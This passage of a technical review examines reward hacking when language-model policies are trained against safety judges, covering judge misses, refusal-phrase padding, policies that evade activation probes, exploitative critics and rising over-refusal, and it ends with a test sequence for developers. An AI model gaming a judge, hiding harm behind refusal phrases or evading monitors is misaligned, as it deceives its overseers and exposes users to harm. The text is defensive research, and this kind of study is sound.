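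A second judge would catch only some of the misses. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30 replies, compared with about 3 expected if the two judges erred independently. Raising Jev's threshold to 0.99 cut its confident misses from 11.2% of harmful replies to 1.9%, but sent 63% of all replies to the stronger judge, which removes most of the savings.

### When the share rises and the amount falls

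During training, the researchers track confident misses with two rates. The gate-pass rate is the share of harmful replies that are confident misses, and the passed-harm rate is the share of all replies to harmful prompts that are confident misses. The two rates can move in opposite directions, as they did in one run with Llama-3.1-8B. The table scales that run's figures to 10,000 replies to harmful prompts, using Qwen3Guard's labels to identify the harmful replies.

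| | First 50 steps | Steps 150–299 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 1,030 | 300 |
| Jev flagged them or was unsure | 882 | 246 |
| Jev confidently passed them | 148 | 54 |
| Confident misses as a share of harmful replies | 14% | 18% |
| Confident misses as a share of all replies | 1.48% | 0.54% |

The number of confident misses fell by almost two-thirds. Their share rose from 14% to 18% only because the harm that Jev flagged or doubted fell even faster, by 72%, so the rise doesn't show that the policy was learning to hide harm from the judge.

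A run passes this stage if the 95% interval for the change in the passed-harm rate lies entirely below zero. If the interval lies entirely above zero, the policy is producing more harm that the judge confidently misses, which Lee and colleagues call escape. Any other result goes to human readers.

Eleven training runs used Jev's probability as the reward for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As measured by Qwen3Guard, missed harm fell in all 11, and seven runs passed outright. As measured by the second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, it fell in 10.

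### A probability or a yes-or-no verdict

The researchers also tried a reward of 1 whenever Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Another version kept the probability but added a score for helpfulness on harmless prompts. A third took its probabilities from WildGuard instead of Jev.

The table shows results, in percent, from two Llama runs for each reward. HarmBench is a benchmark of harmful requests. The over-refusal column uses 1,319 harmless requests that look harmful. The last column compares replies to ordinary requests with the untrained model's replies.

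| Reward | Confident misses, early to late | HarmBench attack success | Over-refusal | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | not applicable | 28.7 | 28.7 | 50 |
| Jev's probability | 1.48 to 0.54; 1.74 to 1.30 | 4.0; 15.3 | 25.6; 15.7 | 22.7; 34.1 |
| Jev's yes-or-no verdict | 2.41 to 3.93; 2.00 to 3.74 | 16.3; 16.7 | 9.0; 24.0 | 27.5; 33.9 |
| Jev's probability, with helpfulness | 1.25 to 0.47; 1.43 to 0.47 | 1.7; 3.3 | 42.8; 22.9 | 59.4; 53.2 |
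| WildGuard's probability | 0.27 to 0.21; 0.16 to 0.21 | 4.0; 6.3 | 59.1; 19.6 | 40.3; 45.2 |

The yes-or-no reward met the criterion for escape in both runs, although the judge was the same. A developer who looked only at HarmBench would have approved it, because attack success still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%.

The reason for the escape is unclear. A yes-or-no reward gives the same score to a reply with a 45% probability of harm as to one with a 1% probability, so it doesn't reward the policy for moving from a borderline reply to a clearly safe one. It also gave all eight replies identical scores in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, and such groups provide no training signal. With probabilities, this happened in 70% to 75% of groups. Lee and colleagues add that the yes-or-no scores in the remaining groups were much more spread out, but GRPO divides by that spread, so the difference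 shouldn't matter much by itself. When measured with Qwen3Guard, the increase was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, and gpt-oss-120b's ratings showed no significant change on those prompts. The researchers didn't try the yes-or-no reward on Qwen2.5-7B.

Adding the helpfulness score produced the best results on HarmBench, with attack success falling from 28.7% to at most 3.3%. It also improved the policy's answers to ordinary requests, which had become short under the probability reward and usually lost to the untrained model's. With the helpfulness score, Llama's answers won more often than not. They were still about 30% shorter than the untrained model's, so padding doesn't explain the wins.

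Over-refusal remained a problem. It rose in one of the two Llama runs with the helpfulness score. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 17.9% to 70.2% in one run and to 26.6% in the other.

### A policy that refuses and then complies

The WildGuard runs are the closest thing to direct evidence that reinforcement learning against a safety judge can teach refusal-phrase padding. WildGuard's confident misses stayed rare when Qwen3Guard graded the replies, but rose in both runs when gpt-oss-120b did. The rise was significant in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01% of replies to harmful prompts. Most of the replies behind that rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

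The policy had apparently found the refusal-phrase shortcut that Feng and colleagues traced to WildGuard's training data.

Qwen3Guard labeled only 18 of the 310 late replies unsafe. A developer using Qwen3Guard as the only reference judge would have missed the problem, and the HarmBench results didn't reveal it either. On StrongREJECT, another benchmark of harmful requests, both policies were slightly worse than the untrained model, but the difference was significant for only one run and one reference judge, and nobody checked these replies by hand.

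### What human readers found

Two people labeled 200 replies from the last 50 steps of two runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. The sample included 60 replies that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had labeled unsafe or controversial. Only 13.3% of these received a final human label of "harmful", so Lee and colleagues estimate that the reference judges overstate confident misses seven- to ninefold.

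The human labels are also uncertain. Agreement between the annotators was only 0.21 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement, and they never both called the same confident miss harmful. When they disagreed, the final label followed one designated annotator.

Ten of the replies that Jev had confidently passed received a final label of "harmful". GPT-4o-mini flagged none of the ten, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged one, the same reply. Lee and colleagues conclude that even frontier judges miss much of what Jev misses. However, the judges may have been right about some of these replies and the designated annotator wrong.

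GPT-4o-mini served as a second judge for only the replies that Jev was unsure about. It caught seven of the nine harmful ones but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. When these verdicts became part of the reward, Llama's over-refusal rate rose to 49.7% and 39.3%. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using such judges to monitor training rather than to supply the reward.

### Training a judge on empty replies

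A developer can also try to fix the judge. After their policy learned to announce solutions without giving any, Zhao and colleagues trained new judges to reject such replies. They had GPT-4o-mini solve 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labeled it as incorrect. These sentences typically restate the task and contain no answer. The researchers added these examples to 160,000 ordinary graded replies and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on the combined set.

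The table gives false-positive rates for ten empty replies, such as punctuation marks and opening phrases, on five sets of questions. None of the ten was in the added training data.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Worst case | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no extra training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
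| Qwen2.5-7B, with 20,000 empty replies added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

The ordinary examples produced most of the improvement in the average, but the empty replies removed most of what was left without making the judge noticeably less accurate. The added examples need no human labels, so the extra cost is small.

However, a reply with no content should be easier to reject than a padded reply that is wrong or harmful. These results also come from fixed replies, and Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge had looked better on fixed replies before a policy exploited it.

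Other remedies were less reliable. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason first and taking a majority vote raised its average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the grading prompt helped a lot in mathematics, where the judge can compare the reply with the reference answer alone, but a safety judge usually needs the request to understand the reply.

For safety, the equivalent training examples would be harmful replies with added refusal phrases, disclaimers or claims of good purpose, labeled harmful. The developer should also add the same text to harmless replies and label those harmless, so that the judge doesn't learn to treat a refusal phrase as a sign of harm. This method is untested.

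### Adding a critic

In debate training, a critic tries to show the judge what is wrong with a reply. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics. One policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, was both solver and critic. It wrote a solution, then argued in a separate turn that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both texts and voted eight times. If six of the eight votes accepted the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

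Only the solver's first answer matters after training. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defense attorney. They accept that it may lie, as long as the solver learns to write correct answers.

Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of the solutions contained commentary written as if by the judge or a critic. This padding, written for the judge, disappeared when training included a real critic. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

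The two-point gain is modest, but the stability is more useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

With debate, the policy also needed more training steps to reach its peak, because half of each batch trained the critic and Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

The main failure was that the critic began to exploit the judge. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers limited critiques to 150 words and penalized any excess. Debate had moved the length problem from the reply to the critique, where a length limit does not harm the user but may cut off a useful objection. Even short critiques often relied on bold type, capital letters and quibbles about the wording of the problem. When the researchers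 weakened the judge, the critic also invented quotations. Letting the solver reply to the critique partly made up for the weaker judge.

In safety grading, a critic could point out a phishing email that follows a refusal phrase. But a critic rewarded only for objections might call useful answers harmful and would find little to attack in a plain refusal, so the policy could learn to refuse too often. On harmless requests, the critic might instead have to argue that the reply refuses or evades. Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics and expect it to be harder to tell persuasion from sound argument on subjective tasks.

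### Monitors that penalize or filter

A monitor checks replies only for signs of cheating and leaves the main reward in place. When it flags a reply, the developer can subtract a penalty from the reward or use screening, which drops the reply from the training update. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares the two methods, mainly on programming problems where the policy, Qwen3-4B, could overwrite the function that tested its code.

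If the monitor's mistakes are random, the average reward under a penalty is easy to calculate. A program earns 0.5 for running and 3 for passing the tests, and loses 3 if it is flagged. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, overwriting the tests earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns more, 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. Cheating would earn more than honesty if the monitor's accuracy were below 82.5%. If honest attempts always succeeded, as plain refusals of harmful requests nearly do, any monitor better than chance would be enough to make honesty earn more.

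Real monitors did worse than simulated monitors with random errors because their mistakes were not random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than a language-model judge that was at least as accurate before training. With the language-model judge, the share of cheating replies that included an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. This looks like padding that the policy learned to add to reassure the judge. However, the correlation between these explanations and the judge's mistakes was only about 0.03, so they may have contributed little.

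Heavier penalties suppressed cheating more often but had side effects. Some monitors were probes, small classifiers that read the policy's internal activations. Under penalties, the policy learned to change its activations so that the probe no longer recognized cheating. Screening prevented this, although the policy could still exploit mistakes that the probe had made from the start. Screening had no advantage for language-model judges. In the harshest setup, 40% of runs degenerated into giving only wrong answers.

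Stronger judges made better monitors. Four judges scored about the same on a fixed test, but a policy monitored by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the problems by the end of training, compared with 12.7% under the less capable Qwen3 235B. Tricks the policy learned against one judge also worked on others. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge that monitored training and by 30% to 34% for three judges the policy had never faced. A reference judge can therefore become less reliable during training even if it has no part in the reward.

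Wong and colleagues then combined a lower flagging threshold, easier training problems and a stronger judge. On medical questions, this reduced the policy's tendency to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis by 23 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without that loophole. For short biographies, it eliminated the increase in invented facts, which the original judge had not reduced. This combination requires an extra judge call for every reply and produces more false alarms, each of which would penalize or discard a good reply in safety training.

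### Judging without an answer key

Safety judges rarely have a reference answer. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how badly training can go without one. A small Qwen3 model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers, and learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Its acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

If a is the policy's accuracy and FNR is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth is

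gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR

where FPR is the false-positive rate. The gap can't exceed 1 − a, so a policy that is usually wrong gives a judge the most room for error. Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by stopping the policy from reasoning before it answered. With reasoning allowed, accuracy on a similar test was about 84% and the gap only 9 points.

Panels of judges were of limited help. After training, judges from three model families still unanimously accepted 55% of wrong answers. Judges that respond to the same quality, such as how plausible a solution looks, err on the same answers, as Jev and Llama Guard 3 did. Training with the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73% and didn't improve accuracy.

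The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The method therefore needs a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, writing its own answer first made the smallest judge slightly worse.

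Stronger judges also help when they don't commit first, but not reliably. Wang, whose judges also had no answer key, measured how far each judge's false-positive rate rose during training, as a share of the largest possible rise. For the smaller policy, the share was 98% with a Qwen2.5 judge of 1.5 billion parameters, 82% with 3 billion and 37% with 7 billion. Size alone is a poor guide, though, because the share was 67% with a Llama judge of 8 billion parameters and 85% with an OLMo judge of 7 billion.

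A developer who can't afford a stronger judge could change the training algorithm instead. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalizes large gradients, which steers the policy away from regions where small changes to the policy sharply alter the reward. On school mathematics, training with the penalty and a weaker judge matched the results of training with a stronger judge and no penalty. The paper warns that with some rewards the method could itself cause reward hacking.

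Many different replies to the same request can be safe, so a safety judge has no single answer to commit to. It could instead decide, before reading the reply, whether the request calls for a refusal and which content would be harmful. Li and colleagues' safety rubrics similarly list the possible harms of each request, and they improved agreement with human labels. Zhou leaves such commitments for open-ended tasks to future work, and it isn't known whether they would remain effective while a policy trains against them.

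### A test sequence for a safety reward

A developer could combine these checks as follows.

1. Fix the judge's question and threshold on one set of human-labeled replies, then check them on another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned to 80% agreement with people on a small set of code repositories reached only 51.9% on the full set. That result is not about safety, but the same risk applies to the 100 replies used for Jev's threshold.
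2. Count the judge's errors in each direction. Then add refusal phrases, disclaimers and claims of good purpose to the same replies, at the start and at the end, and grade them again. This step has the strongest evidence behind it, because Zhou and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both found serious weaknesses in safety judges this way.
3. Measure the exposure of each kind of padding, as described earlier. For Lyu and colleagues, this took only about 5% as many replies as one training run, but their evidence comes from mathematics.
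4. If the judge fails, rewrite its grading prompt or retrain it on padded replies, and repeat the two previous steps. A new prompt worked for one safety judge on fixed replies, while the evidence for retraining comes from judges of correctness. Debate is still an experiment for safety rewards.
5. Run a short training test with the judge's probability as the reward and a helpfulness score on harmless requests. Have two reference judges from different model families track both the share and the amount of missed harm. Lee and colleagues provide direct evidence for this step, but only from two policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters.
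6. Have people read replies that the judge confidently passed, especially those on which the reference judges disagree, and some of the replies with the highest rewards. Human readers found errors by the reference judges in both the Jev study and Liu and colleagues' experiment.
7. Test several checkpoints on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look harmful. In one Llama run with GPT-4o-mini's yes-or-no verdicts as the reward, HarmBench attack success was 73.0% at step 100, 1.7% at step 200 and 7.7% at step 300.
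8. When the judge's provider releases a new version, repeat the second step, check that the threshold still holds, and monitor any training run that uses the new version. Rescoring 4,324 replies with a new version of Jev cost $0.14, and at least 98% of the verdicts on each dataset stayed the same. That was a single update, and replacing the judge with a different one means starting again from the first step.
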